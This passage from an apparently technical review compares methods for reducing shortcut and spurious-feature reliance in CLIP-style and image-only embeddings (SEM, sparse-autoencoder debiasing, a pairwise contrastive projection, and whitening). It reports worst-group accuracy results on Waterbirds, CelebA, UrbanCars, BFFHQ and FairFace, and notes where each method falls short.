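SEM helped considerably on Waterbirds even without the name of the spurious attribute, although its scoring rule should tend to preserve a strong water feature in "waterbird". On CelebA, SEM without a name made no difference for one encoder and hurt the other, while naming gender brought gains of 8 to 11 points. The effect of naming is harder to isolate on Waterbirds because the versions with attribute prompts also amplify class-specific features. When Guimard and colleagues switched off this amplification in a version with attribute prompts but no paraphrases, worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 fell from 62.4% to 44.5%, which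 is below the result without any attribute name.

Mertia and colleagues tested the nameless version on UrbanCars, where it reached 61.29% under prompt similarity, slightly better than *FairerCLIP*. It matched PRISM on BFFHQ at 88.4%, but on BAR it lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.7% to 66.2%. It changes only the text embeddings, so it cannot improve a linear head, which doesn't use them.

Methods that use sparse features can still need attribute labels. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder without labels but needs them to decide which features to switch off. For each group, such as women, the method finds the features that are active in at least 90% of that group's examples but in less than 90% of any other group's, and switches off the most active one. With a mid-sized CLIP, applying this to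 the text embeddings reduced gender skew on FairFace from 0.219 to 0.071 for adjectives. With a larger encoder, the skew for adjectives fell only from 0.199 to 0.163, and the skew for activities rose from 0.232 to 0.269.

Mertia and colleagues propose a method that finds shortcuts by comparing pairs of pictures. On UrbanCars, two pictures of the same class on the same type of background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered this to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584. Two cars of different classes on the same type of background are therefore almost as similar as two cars of the same class on different backgrounds. Among all 16 million cross-class pairs in the training set, 18.1% share at least one shortcut. Among the 986 most similar of these pairs, 94.8% share at least one and 47.6% share both shortcuts.

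The method learns a matrix W that separates these pairs. If s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings after multiplication by W, the contributions to the loss are

very similar pair, different classes: max(0, s − m₁)
dissimilar pair, same class: max(0, m₂ − s)

where m₁ and m₂ are margins beyond which a pair has no further effect. The second part keeps each class together. Both are necessary. In one run, accuracy where both shortcuts mislead was 83.9% with the full loss, 48.4% with only the first part and 6.5% with only the second. Averaged over three runs, the full method reached 81.18% under either classification rule.

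It needs a class label for every training picture, while PRISM, RoboShot and SEM do not under prompt similarity. The fair baseline is therefore the linear head on untreated embeddings, which scores 38.71%, and the gain over it is still 42 points. Mertia and colleagues also chose the thresholds and margins on validation data. In UrbanCars, class and shortcuts are uncorrelated in the validation pictures, so even plain accuracy on them favors a model that ignores both shortcuts. A user whose validation pictures contain the same shortcuts as the training set could not rely on accuracy in this way.

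The method also depends on exceptions to the correlation. If every urban car were in a city and every country car in a field, no cross-class pair would share a background. On BFFHQ with 0.5% exceptions, the method beat PRISM by less than a point under either rule, and with 5% it led by 3 to 8 points. In datasets with closely related classes, such as species of ape, the most similar cross-class pairs may show similar animals rather than similar backgrounds.

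Changing the encoder had nearly the same effect on UrbanCars as this correction. An untreated linear head on the image-only encoder DINOv3 correctly classified 80.65% of the images in which both shortcuts are misleading. The new method raised that to 83.87%, a gain of two images.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) assumes that shortcuts tend to be the features that vary most. A linear head usually relies on such features because it can use them with small weights. Suppose the background coordinate is 5 or −5 and the bird coordinate is 1 or −1. To score one class at least 1 and the other at most −1, the head needs a weight of 0.2 on the background or 1 on the bird. Training penalises squared weights, either explicitly or as a side effect of gradient descent, so the penalty is 0.04 for using the background and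 1 for using the bird.

Whitening transforms the embeddings so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In a simulation with a shortcut that matched the class 90% of the time, an ordinary linear classifier relied on the shortcut and used random noise to memorise the exceptions. After whitening, it classified even the worst group almost perfectly, as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples. When there were more noise coordinates than examples, it still did much better than without whitening. The paper's theorem gives the limiting weights for that case. With the simulation's settings, the real feature has about 46 times as much influence as the shortcut, after adjusting for their different scales.

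Whitening requires no labels, and the linear head requires only class labels. Holstege and colleagues report gains on standard benchmarks and from combining whitening with existing corrections. But if a shortcut varies no more than the class feature, whitening should do little to reduce its influence. On UrbanCars, changing the background lowered similarity by almost the same amount as changing the class, so the background may not stand out enough for whitening to help much.
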